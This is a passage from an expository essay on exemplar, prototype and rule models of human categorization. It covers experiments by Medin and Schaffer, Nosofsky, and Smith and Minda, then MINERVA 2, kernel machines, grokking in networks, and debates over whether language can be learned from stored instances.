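| Average errors while learning, faces | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Correct on the later test, shapes | 78% | 88% |
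| Correct on the later test, faces | 97% | 97% |

The two items, 1110 and 1010, differ only on the second feature, which is almost useless for telling the categories apart. Three of the five members of A have the value 1 there, and so do two of the four members of B. People found 1010 easier while learning, but a prototype model could not predict this with any choice of feature weights. If it ignored the second feature, it would predict a tie.

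The evidence for this well-known result is mixed. With shapes, the difference in learning errors was statistically reliable, but the difference on the later test was not. With schematic faces, the difference in errors was reliable only among the 14 people who mastered the task, all of whom also responded faster to 1010. The context model ranked the difficulty of the training items better than its rivals, with correlations of 0.99 against 0.81 for shapes and 0.95 against 0.88 for faces. On the later tests, which included new items, it was barely ahead, at 0.81 against 0.79 for shapes and 0.92 against 0.89 for faces.

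The fourth experiment tested whether items seem familiar because they resemble stored ones. People wrongly called a training card "new" 3 percent of the time if it closely resembled four other training cards, and 10 percent if it closely resembled one. They correctly called an unseen card "new" 24 percent of the time if it closely resembled four training cards, and 38 percent if it closely resembled two. So both kinds of card seemed more familiar when people had seen more cards like them.

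These experiments are good evidence that people do not simply add up separate features. They are weaker evidence that people store instances, because another theory makes most of the same predictions, as Medin and Schaffer acknowledge. On that theory, people keep count of how often each combination of features occurs in a category. A card with four features would add to fifteen counts, which seems laborious, but the counts would still summarize the category rather than store its instances.

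### Predicting categories from identification errors

An exemplar model is easier to believe if researchers measure similarity before they look at how people categorize. *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* (Nosofsky, 1989) used this approach with sixteen semicircles. Each had one of four sizes and contained a line at one of four angles, from 50 to 62 degrees. The largest and smallest sizes differed by less than a millimeter.

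One group of students learned to identify the size and angle of each semicircle from a glimpse of 150 milliseconds. Nosofsky used their mistakes to map the semicircles, placing those that were often confused close together. Four other groups learned to sort the same semicircles into two categories. The categories depended on size for one group and on angle for another. For the third group, small semicircles with high angles were in the same category as large ones with low angles. For the last, a diagonal line across the grid of sizes and angles separated the categories.

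To predict how often people would put each semicircle in each category, he kept the map fixed and adjusted only three numbers for each group: sensitivity, attention to angle, and any general preference for one category. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers the model explained, both with these adjustments and with the weights for size and angle held at their values from the identification task.

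| Division learned | Attention adjusted | Attention fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Angle | 99.6% | 86.4% |
| Small with high angle, large with low | 95.2% | 83.1% |
| Diagonal | 98.4% | 85.0% |

One of the largest semicircles, with an angle of 54 degrees, shows why attention matters. It was new to the group that had learned to divide by angle, and it looked most like a trained semicircle of the same size from the high-angle category. With attention fixed, the model predicted that people would put it in the low-angle category only 18 percent of the time. With attention shifted towards angle, the model predicted 56 percent, and people actually put it there 57 percent of the time.

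He had also predicted categorization from identification errors in a 1986 study, but with only two participants, who saw the items more than 12,000 times. He had to assume they had added the test items to their memories as they went along. The later study avoided this assumption by showing each test item only twice.

The close fit has limits as evidence. Nosofsky left out more than a third of the students for performing below a set standard and averaged the answers of the rest. He also didn't fit any rival model to the data. One rival was general recognition theory, developed by F. Gregory Ashby and his colleagues. It assumes that the same item looks slightly different each time, and that people divide the psychological space into regions, one for each answer.

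Nosofsky showed that this theory can produce exactly the same boundary as an exemplar model. Suppose that perceptions of each item scatter around its true position in a bell curve, and that people choose the more likely category. The boundary then lies where the summed Gaussian similarities to the two categories are equal, provided that

c · wₘ = 1/(2σₘ²)

where σₘ is the spread of perceptions on dimension *m*. A person who learned where to draw the boundary could therefore give nearly the same answers as one who consulted stored instances.

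The study also found an exception to the exponential law of generalization. A Gaussian curve with straight-line distance fitted the identification errors better than an exponential curve did, perhaps because people could barely tell the semicircles apart.

### Early learning and larger categories

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, objected that the design of the usual experiments favored exemplar models. Most used only about four items per category, and items from opposite categories were nearly as similar to each other as items from the same category. With so few items to learn, people may memorize the answer to each. Researchers also tended to model performance only at the end of training, when people had seen every item many times.

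Smith and Minda instead had students learn fourteen six-letter nonsense words, seven in each of two categories. Each category had a prototype, such as *gafuzi* or *wysero*. In one version, every word shared at least four letters with the prototype of its category. In the other, six of the seven words in each category shared at least five letters with their prototype, and the seventh was an exception that shared five letters with the opposite prototype. They fitted both models to each person separately, at successive stages of training. The table shows each model's average error in an experiment with 560 trials per person, where lower is better. The small categories had four members each.

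| Categories and stage | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with exceptions, first 168 trials | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Large, with exceptions, last 168 trials | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Small, last 168 trials | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The prototype model was never ahead with small categories, but it was usually ahead at first with large ones. Its lead was only 0.07 even when Smith and Minda fitted the models to 500 simulated learners who used only prototypes, so a slight lead in the human data could still reflect prototype use. Drawings of insect-like creatures gave similar results to the words. In one of the two experiments on large categories without exceptions, however, the models did about equally well at first.

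The exceptions are more informative than the overall fit. For more than 200 trials, people put them in the wrong category about as reliably as they put ordinary words in the right one, despite feedback on every trial. This is hard to explain with an exemplar model, because each exception is identical to its own stored copy. Simple rules don't explain the results any better. For the large categories with exceptions, the best rule based on one or two letters gave average errors of 1.70 and 1.14, compared with about 0.50 for the prototype model.

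Smith and Minda propose that people use a mixture of strategies, first guessing, then relying on prototypes, and eventually memorizing individual items. Prototypes remained the main influence until about trial 400 for the large categories that had exceptions, but were never the main influence for the small categories.

Memorization in this mixture, unlike the process in the context model, helps a person only with the item they have memorized, not with similar ones. This makes it much closer to a lookup table than to a kernel machine.

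### Does response scaling explain the results?

Nosofsky and Zaki answered these findings in *Exemplar and Prototype Models Revisited* (2002). They argued that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how decisively they respond. When Nosofsky and Zaki added γ, the exponent on each category's summed similarity, an exemplar model accounted for the results.

The table shows the effect of γ for the large categories with exceptions, assuming equal attention to all six letters. When memory is blurred, each mismatched letter scores 0.72 instead of 0.07.

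| Exemplar model | Prototype correct | Exception correct |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred memory, γ = 1 | 73% | 40% |
| Sharp memory, γ = 1 | 95% | 91% |
| Blurred memory, γ = 3 | 95% | 23% |

Only the last row resembles what people did early in training. Without γ, a model that is accurate enough on the prototypes is far more accurate than people were on the exceptions.

Smith and Minda had anticipated this reply and thought it was too easy. They found that γ let an exemplar model match a prototype model almost perfectly, and most closely when γ was about 3 and sensitivity about 2. The values that fit people's early answers were nearly the same, 3.4 and 2.0. Smith and Minda concluded that γ "can be a prototype in exemplar clothing", and that it is simpler to say that people are using prototypes.

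But leaving γ out isn't neutral either. If similarity to a prototype falls exponentially with distance, then raising it to the power γ gives

[exp(−c · d)]^γ = exp(−γc · d)

which only changes the sensitivity from *c* to γ*c*. Such a prototype model can therefore already be as decisive as it needs to be. An exemplar model can't get the same effect from its sensitivity, because it adds up similarities before comparing the categories. Smith and Minda's prototype model adds up matching features instead, but it is decisive too. If a person never guesses, it predicts that they will always classify the prototype correctly.

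There is also a plausible process behind γ. In 1997, Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri proposed that people recall instances one at a time and answer when one category is far enough ahead. Suppose that each recalled instance belongs to A with probability *p*, and that the person waits until one category leads by three. The probability that they answer A is

p³ / [p³ + (1 − p)³]

which is the response rule with γ = 3. This version makes a further prediction, that people will take longer over items for which *p* is near one half. If a value of γ chosen to fit people's answers also predicts how long they take, it helps to explain their behavior. If researchers adjust it only to fit the answers, it merely accommodates them, and Smith and Minda's complaint is fair.

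Nosofsky and Zaki's better argument is that Smith and Minda tested people only on the words used in training, so they never checked whether prototypes predict how people generalize to new items. When Nosofsky and Zaki included new items, the exemplar model predicted people's answers better than the prototype models did. The dispute over early learning remains open, but this result makes it unlikely that people usually store only a prototype.

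### Evidence from brain imaging

If two models predict the same answers, brain activity might show which one people are using. Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love took this approach in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation* (2013). They scanned people who had learned Medin and Schaffer's categories of five and four items. Brain activity matched an exemplar model's calculations of similarity more closely than a prototype model's.

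Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova found the opposite in 2018, using cartoon animals that varied on more features. Each animal's similarity to a prototype correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in the front of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The difference between the two studies is consistent with Smith and Minda's claim that the structure of the categories affects what people store.

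In *Tracking Prototype and Exemplar Representations in the Brain across Learning* (2020), Bowman, Zeithamova and Takako Iwashita found both prototype and exemplar signals in one task. During learning, the same two regions tracked prototypes, while parts of the frontal and parietal cortex tracked exemplars. Only the prototype signal remained in the final test. Smith and Minda's learners had moved the other way, from prototypes to individual items, so people may not adopt the two strategies in a fixed order.

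This kind of imaging evidence is indirect. Brain activity can rise and fall with a model's calculations even if the brain doesn't perform them, and the two models' calculations are often correlated. The studies support the view that people can represent categories at more than one level of detail, but they don't show how much each level contributes to an answer.

### Evidence for rules

Rules are a greater challenge to the premise than prototypes are, because people can apply a rule without judging similarity. In *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning* (1994), Nosofsky himself, with Palmeri and Stephen McKinley, proposed that people form simple rules and memorize occasional exceptions to them. The proposal explained many of the results that had supported exemplar models, including those on Medin and Schaffer's categories. Different people would settle on different rules, so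 the average of their answers could look like the output of an exemplar model even if no individual followed that model. This is a serious problem for any test that relies on group averages, including Medin and Schaffer's and Nosofsky's.

Other researchers have looked for behavior that similarity can't easily produce. Michael Erickson and Kruschke taught people a rule with a few exceptions, then tested them on items outside the range they had trained on. People mostly followed the rule, even when the nearest trained item was an exception. In 1998, Erickson and Kruschke proposed a model with one part for rules, another for exemplars, and a mechanism that learns when to use each. Nosofsky and Mark Johansen replied in 2000 that exemplar models could explain several such results if people attend to features selectively.

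The way people improve is harder to explain with ALCOVE. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* reports that people learning a simple rule often jump from near chance to near perfect, as if they had suddenly discovered it. ALCOVE improves gradually, since each error changes its weights only a little. Neural networks also learn by small corrections, but people apparently learn in some other way in tasks like these.

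### If people use several strategies

Exemplar and prototype models may not be rivals in the way these experiments assume. In 1991, Nosofsky proved that John Anderson's rational model of categorization contains the context model as a special case. Anderson's learner sorts items into groups and uses the groups to predict what a new item will be like. For features with two values, the model estimates the probability that a member of a group has a given value as

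(m + β) / (n + 2β)

where *n* is the number of items in the group, *m* is the number that have the value, and β is a constant that allows for values the group has not shown yet.

Suppose that every remembered item forms a group of its own. The probability is then (1 + β)/(1 + 2β) for a value that matches the item and β/(1 + 2β) for one that doesn't. Each mismatch therefore multiplies the probability by

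s = β / (1 + β)

compared with a match, which is the context model's rule. With β = 0.25, *s* is 0.2. If all members of a category instead form a single group, the learner needs to store only how often each value occurs, and the model behaves much like a prototype model. In between, a learner might have one group for large dogs and another for small ones.

On this scale, the people in Smith and Minda's experiments began near one group per category and ended near one group per item. Asking whether people use exemplars then means asking how finely they divide their categories, which can change with practice.

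Most of this evidence is compatible with the premise that human categorization is at least partly exemplar-based. Support for the premise is strongest for small categories with many irregular members and for people who know the individual items well, and weakest for categories defined by simple rules that people can state. Evidence for prototypes weakens the argument from precedent less than it weakens exemplar theory, because comparing a new item with a prototype still means judging by similarity. A mind that used one prototype per category would be kernel-like in a looser sense, though it would not be consulting stored instances.

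Smith and Minda's mixture is a more awkward possibility, because it would make the skeptic partly right. People would generalize by prototypes and recall trained items only by exact match, so their use of individual memories would resemble a lookup table. New items that resemble an exception could test this. In Smith and Minda's large categories, the prototypes can be coded as 000000 for A and 111111 for B, with one digit per letter. One exception in A is then 111101, and the new item 101101 differs from it by one letter. The new item shares four of its six letters with B's prototype, so a person who relied on prototypes would put it in B about 67 percent of the time. In an exemplar model with sharp memories, its similarity to the exception lowers the probability of B to 52 percent, or 56 percent with γ = 3. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to give well-practiced people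 many such items and fit each person's answers separately, because an average over people who use different strategies could fall anywhere between the two predictions.

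## Whether weighing stored instances is more than looking up an answer

Even if people classify new cases by matching them against remembered instances, a skeptic can say that this is only looking up an answer. Whether the skeptic is right depends on how exact the match has to be, what the process returns, and where its measure of similarity comes from.

### Strict and graded matching

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, sort ways of using stored knowledge by two properties. A new item may have to match the stored information exactly, or it may match by degrees. The stored information may be as detailed as the new item, or it may be more abstract. This gives four kinds of process:

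| Stored information | Exact match required | Match by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| As detailed as the new item | Memory bank | Exemplar model |
| More abstract than the new item | Rule | Some prototype models |

Hahn and Chater's example is an unfamiliar animal that is large, brown and furry, has teeth and barks. The rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" ignores size, color and teeth, but the animal must meet both conditions. An exemplar model compares all of the animal's features with those of remembered animals and doesn't need a perfect match with any of them. In a memory bank, each condition is so detailed that it fits only one animal. They point out that such a system, which is effectively a lookup table, has no basis for generalizing.

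A lookup table and an exemplar model can contain the same records. The table is a mere lookup table because it combines detailed records with strict matching. Rules also require strict matching, but few skeptics think this makes applying a rule mindless. So showing that a system stores instances isn't enough to show that it only looks things up.

People can use the same piece of knowledge as a rule or as a basis for reasoning by similarity. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this to a particular monkey, or can guess that gorillas like bananas too because they resemble monkeys.

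However, anyone can redescribe a rule as a judgment of similarity by counting two items as identical if the rule gives the same answer for both, and as completely different if it doesn't. Hahn and Chater therefore require that a system actually compare a representation of the new item with a stored representation. Without this requirement, they note, a pond would count as judging similarity whenever similar rocks made similar splashes.

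By this standard, Domingos's theorem doesn't place a trained network anywhere in the table, because it doesn't show that the network compares a query with representations of its training items. The standard also weakens the argument from precedent, because Ashby and Rosedahl's model of the brain has no representations of particular animals to compare.

### A summary that nobody stored

A skeptic can accept that matches may be inexact and still say that the answer itself was in memory all along. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, described an exemplar model for which this isn't true. In the model, MINERVA 2, every experience leaves its own record, called a trace, even if the same thing has happened before. A trace is a list of features, each with the value 1 (present), −1 (absent) or 0 (unknown). A probe activates all the traces at once:

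1. Compare the probe P with each trace T. Multiply their values for each feature, add up the results, and divide by N, the number of features for which at least one of the two values is not 0. The similarity of trace *i* is S(i) = Σⱼ P(j) T(i, j) / N.
2. Cube the similarity to get the activation of the trace, A(i) = S(i)³.
3. Add up the activations. The total, Σᵢ A(i), is the intensity of the **echo**, the single reply that comes back from memory. It determines how familiar the probe seems.
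4. Multiply each trace by its activation and add up the results, feature by feature. The sums, C(j) = Σᵢ A(i) T(i, j), are the content of the echo.

Cubing makes close matches count for much more than distant ones. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become activations of 0.512 and 0.008, so it takes 64 of the weaker traces to equal one of the stronger, compared with four without cubing.

Suppose someone has met four dogs, each unusual in one way. The memory trace of each dog also includes the word "dog", coded as two more features, both with the value 1.

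| | Barks | Has fur | Has a tail | Is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet dog | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hairless dog | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tailless dog | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unfriendly dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Echo of "dog" | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Echo of "dog that doesn't bark" | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

When the person hears the word "dog", the probe matches every trace on two features out of six. Each similarity is 1/3, and each activation is 1/27, or about 0.037. Three dogs add this amount to the echo's value for barking and the quiet dog subtracts it, which leaves 0.074. The values for friendliness, fur and a tail are the same. The echo therefore represents a friendly, furry dog that barks and has a tail, although the person has never met a dog with all four features.

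If the probe also specifies that the dog doesn't bark, the quiet dog has a similarity of 3/6 and the others have 1/6 each. After cubing, the quiet dog's activation is 27 times as high as any other, so the echo is close to the memory of that one dog. Without cubing, the three barking dogs would cancel it out, and the echo's value for barking would be 0. The same four traces can produce a general idea of a dog or the memory of a particular one, depending on the probe.

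Hintzman ran larger simulations with categories of three, six and nine patterns. Each pattern had thirteen features and differed from its category's prototype on four of them. When he probed the memory with the name of a category, the echo's average correlation with the prototype was 0.62 for the smallest category and 0.79 for the largest. In one typical run with nine patterns, the echo differed from the prototype on only one feature, so it was closer to the prototype than any stored pattern was.

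He also tried the reverse, using a prototype as the probe to retrieve the category's name. The first echo was a blurred mixture of names. But when he used each echo as the next probe, three or four rounds usually produced a nearly perfect copy of one name, most often the right one. In this case the model does return something from memory, though only gradually.

The simulations reproduce the main prototype effects in people, including the slower forgetting of prototypes. This is evidence only about the general pattern of results, because Hintzman didn't try to fit the model to exact scores. In the first simulations, the model also forgot faster than people do, but its forgetting was closer to theirs when he stored six copies of each pattern.

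MINERVA 2 can return something that was never stored in it, which a lookup table can't do, so matching against memory isn't always looking up an answer in that sense. A skeptic may still object that the process is too simple to be thinking, because each value in the echo is a weighted sum of cubed similarities, as in a kernel machine, with the features of the traces as the weights.

In *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*, Jones concludes more broadly from the model that abstraction can happen during retrieval instead of during learning. Most computer models of word meaning combine all of a word's contexts into one summary as they learn, which gives a word like "bank" a single blended meaning. Kwantes's model instead records which documents each word appeared in and retrieves meanings by Hintzman's method. Two synonyms that never appear in the same document have no direct link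 in memory and don't activate each other, but they activate many of the same other words, so their echoes are very similar.

Jones argues that it is simpler to assume one memory store than to assume one for experiences and another for general knowledge. That is reasonable, but a model with one store has to do more work each time it retrieves something. Jones also writes that research on categorization has very much converged on exemplar models, which is too strong given the evidence for prototypes and rules. The models do establish that a system can have general knowledge without storing it separately.

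### Memorizing and generalizing

A learner needs a good measure of similarity to generalize from stored instances, so the old objection that nobody can generalize just by remembering instances is half right. Machine learning researchers can explain precisely what can go wrong.

Suppose someone classifies mushrooms by cap width. They have seen edible ones with caps of 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 centimeters, and poisonous ones with caps of 7, 8, 9 and 10. They have also seen one of 2 centimeters that somebody mistakenly told them was poisonous. The table shows the probability that a mushroom is poisonous under the generalized context model (GCM), using a Gaussian kernel with three length scales.

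| Length scale | New mushroom of 2.1 cm | New mushroom of 8.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | 0.999 | nearly 1 |
| 1 cm | 0.25 | nearly 1 |
| 100 cm | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With the shortest length scale, the learner copies the label of the closest mushroom and repeats the mistake. This is **overfitting**, which means learning the accidents of the training data along with the pattern. With the longest, every remembered mushroom counts about equally, and the answer is always 5/9 because five of the nine were poisonous. Only the middle setting gives sensible answers for both. Engineers usually find such a setting by fitting the learner to part of the data and counting its mistakes on the rest.

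A good length scale may still not be enough if the machine can also adjust the weight of each training item. If two mushrooms have a similarity of 0.98, but one is edible (+1) and the other poisonous (−1), the machine needs weights of 50 and −50 to get both exactly right, since 50 − 50 × 0.98 = 1. A third mushroom, with a similarity of 0.6 to the edible one and 0.5 to the poisonous one, then scores 50 × 0.6 − 50 × 0.5 = 5. That is five times the edible mushroom's score, although the third mushroom isn't much like either.

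The usual remedy is **regularization**, which penalizes large weights. If the machine minimizes its squared errors plus 0.01 times the sum of its squared weights, the weights shrink to about 1.9 and −1.9. The third mushroom then scores 0.19. The two original mushrooms score only 0.04 and −0.04, which barely favors either label. This is reasonable because two nearly identical mushrooms with opposite labels suggest that the measured features don't distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

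ALCOVE faces the same danger because it has adjustable weights for every exemplar. If it is trained on the same items often enough, it can learn almost any set of labels for them, even random ones. Learning in small steps acts as a kind of regularization because it limits the influence of any single item. It also helps if every item is new, as things in daily life usually are, because each error then measures how well the model generalizes.

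Domingos's remark that a kernel machine "simply memorizes the data" is therefore ambiguous. The remark is true if memorizing means keeping the data, or a sum that depends on them. If memorizing means only learning the data by heart, whether the remark is true depends on the kernel and the regularization.

### What makes two things similar

If so much depends on similarity, a skeptic can say that the intelligence lies in whatever decides which things are similar, and that the rest is routine. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related complaint, calling similarity "invidious, insidious, a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He thought that saying John is similar to Bill is uninformative until one adds that both are keen chess players, and that the explanation then comes entirely from the chess.

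Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, in *Respects for Similarity*, take Goodman's complaint seriously but think he went too far. Little else follows from two things being alike in one stated respect, but if they are alike in many, what is true of one is probably true of the other, even in respects nobody has thought of yet. A person who sees a snake that looks like a rattlesnake therefore has good reason to be careful. Goodman also leaves out how people combine many respects into one judgment, which the context model describes.

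They also argue that comparing things helps determine which respects matter. In an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. Apparently Poland drew attention to the division between communist countries and others, and Norway to geography.

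The GCM can describe this reversal but doesn't explain it. Suppose that Austria differs from Sweden only in location and from Hungary only in politics, and that people choose in proportion to similarity. The ratio of Sweden's choices to Hungary's is then

exp( c (w_politics − w_location) )

With a sensitivity of 3, the attention weight for politics would have to be 0.55 when Poland is present and 0.26 when Norway is present. Something other than the similarity formula has to explain the change.

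Some comparisons also require people to work out which parts correspond before they can count what two things have in common. For example, one man might wear a black-and-white striped shirt and red-and-green checkered pants, and another a black-and-white checkered shirt and red-and-green striped pants. Matching the stripes means pairing one man's shirt with the other's pants, and then the colors don't match. Medin and colleagues liken similarity to "two yoked chameleons" because each thing in a comparison affects how people see the other.

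This makes it harder to dismiss human matching as lookup, since the matching itself can take some thought. But it also weakens the argument from precedent, because a kernel that compares fixed lists of features doesn't search for corresponding parts. Human comparison may therefore be kernel-like only for simple things such as colored cards.

Kernel machines can at least learn which features matter, through repeated retraining and reweighting. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced one method of this kind, the **recursive feature machine**. After each round of training, it measures how much the output changes when each input feature changes slightly, and it gives more weight to the features that made a difference. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a version in which the kernel is

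K(x, z) = exp( −γ √[ (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z) ] )

where γ is a sensitivity parameter and M is the table of weights that the machine learns. The numbers on the diagonal of M work like attention weights in the GCM. The other numbers let the machine stretch the space in diagonal directions, which ALCOVE can't do.

Engineers choose the procedure for learning M, but M depends on the data, so the skeptic can't credit the engineers with the whole similarity measure.

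### Exemplar models with a network's measure of similarity

For photographs, researchers can't just list the relevant features, and collecting a similarity judgment for every pair soon becomes impractical. So they have tried combining the two kinds of system that the argument from precedent compares. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a psychological model uses the distances between these lists to predict how people will classify the photographs. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017) tested prototype and exemplar models this way. The models predicted people's answers nearly as well as the consistency of those answers allowed.

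*Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019) used more than 500,000 human classifications of 10,000 photographs in ten categories. The psychological models predicted people's choices well with features from two networks trained to classify images, but not with features designed by hand. Their success thus depended heavily on the measure of similarity. Simple prototype models also did better than exemplar models, the reverse of the usual laboratory result.

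Prototypes may succeed partly because of how the network arranges the photographs, rather than how people remember them. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths explain in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)* that training pushes a network to arrange images so that flat boundaries can separate the categories. Comparing an image with one average per category also produces flat boundaries if the model uses straight-line distance.

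Battleday and colleagues also report that the best predictions come from models that can adjust the network's measure of similarity to fit human judgments, so the network's measure is close to the human one but not the same.

These combined models compare a new item with stored items or averages only in a short last step, after much processing. If human categorization works similarly, "lookup" describes at most that last step, and the main achievement is representing photographs so that those of dogs are close together.

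### From memorized cases to a general method

Nobody thought of MINERVA 2's echo in advance, so the model avoids one of Block's complaints. It doesn't avoid his complaint about elementary processing, though he was vague about what richer processing would be.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes three levels of understanding. At the lowest, a system has a single internal state for a thing it may encounter in many forms. For example, researchers found a state in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. When they forced this state far above its normal maximum, the model replied that it was the bridge. At the second level, a system connects such states into facts and keeps track of changes. At the highest, it stops relying on memorized cases and uses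 a compact method that covers all of them.

An exemplar model with a good measure of similarity might reach something like the lowest level, since it treats different views of a dog as alike. It seems unable to reach the highest level, because it always relies on its stored cases.

Beckmann and Queloz's example of the highest level is the network that memorized answers in modular addition before it learned a general method. Sums wrapped around at 113, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data, the network's accuracy on new problems rose to nearly 100 percent. By then it was treating numbers as rotations of a circle. To add 55 and 71, it turned 55 steps and then 71 more, which made one full turn plus 13 steps, giving the correct answer of 13. It did this on several circles at different speeds, so that only the right answer fitted them all. The network made this change only when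 the researchers penalized large weights, the same remedy that works for the mushrooms.

Kernel machines can make the same change. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), recursive feature machines learning modular arithmetic went from almost no correct answers on new problems to a perfect score. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes that Mallinar and colleagues proved that the machines' learned features carry out a method parallel to the network's. Within each block of the learned table of weights, M, each row repeats the one above it, shifted by one place and wrapping around at the end, much as numbers wrap around in modular arithmetic.

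This is the best evidence against concluding that a kernel machine only looks things up. Before and after the change, the machine's answer was a weighted sum of similarities to the same training problems. The measure of similarity changed, and that let the machine solve new problems instead of only the ones it was trained on.

The result also raises a difficulty for Beckmann and Queloz. By their description, the machine hasn't reached the highest level, because it still uses its training problems every time it answers. Yet it solves every new problem by a method like the network's. It would be better to ask whether a system has a general method than whether it still uses its training examples.

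How much this matters depends on what one is trying to show. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that a system that memorizes can represent the world if representation only requires internal states that carry information about the world. Memorizing is a problem only on stricter views, which require a system to reason about the world.

It can also be hard to say whether a real network is looking up answers. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, leaving out all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It did just as well on those games. Its internal states also recorded the position of the pieces, and when this record was altered, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. So it wasn't looking up sequences of moves, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also cites evidence that it used thousands of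 narrow rules to choose its moves instead of a few general ones. By Hahn and Chater's account, the narrower such rules become, the closer they are to entries in a memory bank.

### Telling lookup from other processes

For a given system and task, the possibilities lead to different predictions. The predictions in the table apply if the general method is correct and the remaining examples are enough to learn it.

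| | New item close to a training item | New item unlike any training item | After learning without one of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Guesses | Guesses | Loses the answer to that item only |
| Exemplar model with a fixed kernel | Usually right | May be right or wrong | Becomes slightly less sure about similar items |
| General method | Right | Right | Answers as before |

If a system behaved as the first row describes, a skeptic would be right that it only looks things up. Behavior matching the middle row would support the comparison with exemplar models, and behavior matching the last row would show that the system had gone beyond its stored cases, whatever formula described it.

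Retraining a large network without one item takes a lot of computation, but researchers can also disable parts of a trained network. In a network trained on modular addition, they disabled the parts that carried out the rotations to see how well it did from memory alone, and they disabled everything else to test the rotations. They found that the general method had formed while the memorized answers were still there, so for a time the network was only partly a lookup table. Its accuracy on new problems became nearly perfect only as the memorized answers disappeared.

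Behavioral tests need care because two different tendencies can produce the same answer. Suppose every red card in training belongs to A, and the test item is a red card that otherwise looks like the members of B. A learner that answers B may be comparing whole cards, as an exemplar model does, or it may have learned a rule about shape because it learns shapes more easily than colors. Dasgupta and colleagues designed their test to measure these tendencies separately and found both in standard networks.

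Whether a network behaves like an exemplar model can depend on where it got its examples. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tended to generalize from exemplars when the examples were in the prompt, but from rules when they had learned the examples in training. Large models trained on language relied more on rules even for examples in the prompt. Domingos's theorem concerns what a network learns in training, and these transformers behaved least like exemplar models when they generalized from what they had learned that way.

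## Whether stored instances can account for language

Most of the evidence for exemplar models comes from people sorting cards, semicircles and dot patterns. Language is a harder test, because speakers constantly produce and understand new sentences. In 1958 the psycholinguist Jean Berko showed that children can form the plural of *wug*, an invented word. If people do this using stored instances, the argument from precedent extends well beyond sorting tasks.

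### A speaker who stores only instances

Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, proposed that speakers store the words and sentences they have heard, but no rules, prototypes or grammatical categories. On this account, they work out unfamiliar forms by analogy with many stored ones, giving more weight to those that are more similar. What counts as similar depends on the task, much as attention weights do in the GCM.

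One of Ambridge's examples is the English past tense. The past tense of *net* is *netted* and that of *jet* is *jetted*, but *bet* and *set* don't change. These verbs all rhyme, so a rule based on sound would treat them alike and get some of them wrong. Dividing them into smaller and smaller groups would eventually produce a list of individual verbs. He argues that every account based on abstractions requires this choice between lumping and splitting.

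An exemplar account needs no groups. Suppose a child has heard the past tense of each of the four verbs once, and each verb has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.3 to the others (invented numbers). When the child needs the past tense of *set*, the total for leaving the verb unchanged is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, from *set* and *bet*. The total for adding *-ed* is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. By the context model's rule, the child says *set* 68 percent of the time and *setted* the rest of the time. Once the child has heard *set* 20 times and the others twice each, the totals are 20.6 and 1.2, and the child says *set* 94 percent of the time.

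The same calculation works for new verbs, such as the invented verb *fet*. The four known verbs give equal totals for *-ed* and no change. If the child has also heard *petted*, *vetted* and *fretted* once each, the totals are 1.5 for *-ed* and 0.6 for no change, so the child says *fetted* 71 percent of the time without a rule for regular verbs. Blything, Ambridge and Lieven contrast this kind of account with a dual-route account, in which people form regular past tenses by rule.

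Ambridge also cites evidence that people retain details an abstract grammar would discard. For example, they do better with sentences whose subject is *he* and whose object is *it*, and with repetitions of a word that sound just like the original. This is good evidence that people store instances, but it doesn't show that they store nothing else.

### Sentences that analogy gets wrong

Some linguists think the proposal fails for grammar. Adger, in *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation*, considers the sentence *Anson kept the picture in the shed*. It can mean that Anson stored the picture there, or that he held on to the picture that was in the shed. But *Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?* can only be a question about where he stored it. Someone who had learned to form questions by analogy with pairs like *Jill liked the picture* and *Which picture did Jill like?* should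 find the question as ambiguous as the statement.

Adger's explanation is that, in the missing meaning, *in the shed* is part of the phrase *the picture in the shed*, and English speakers cannot form a question about something inside such a phrase. That is also why nobody asks *Which shed did Anson keep the picture that was in?* The two cases look different but share a structure, so speakers must have some way to represent it.

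He also argues that analogy can't explain why speakers accept *my neighbor's friend's mother's cat's tail*. Children acquiring English don't hear more than two possessors in a row, yet adults know there is no fixed limit.

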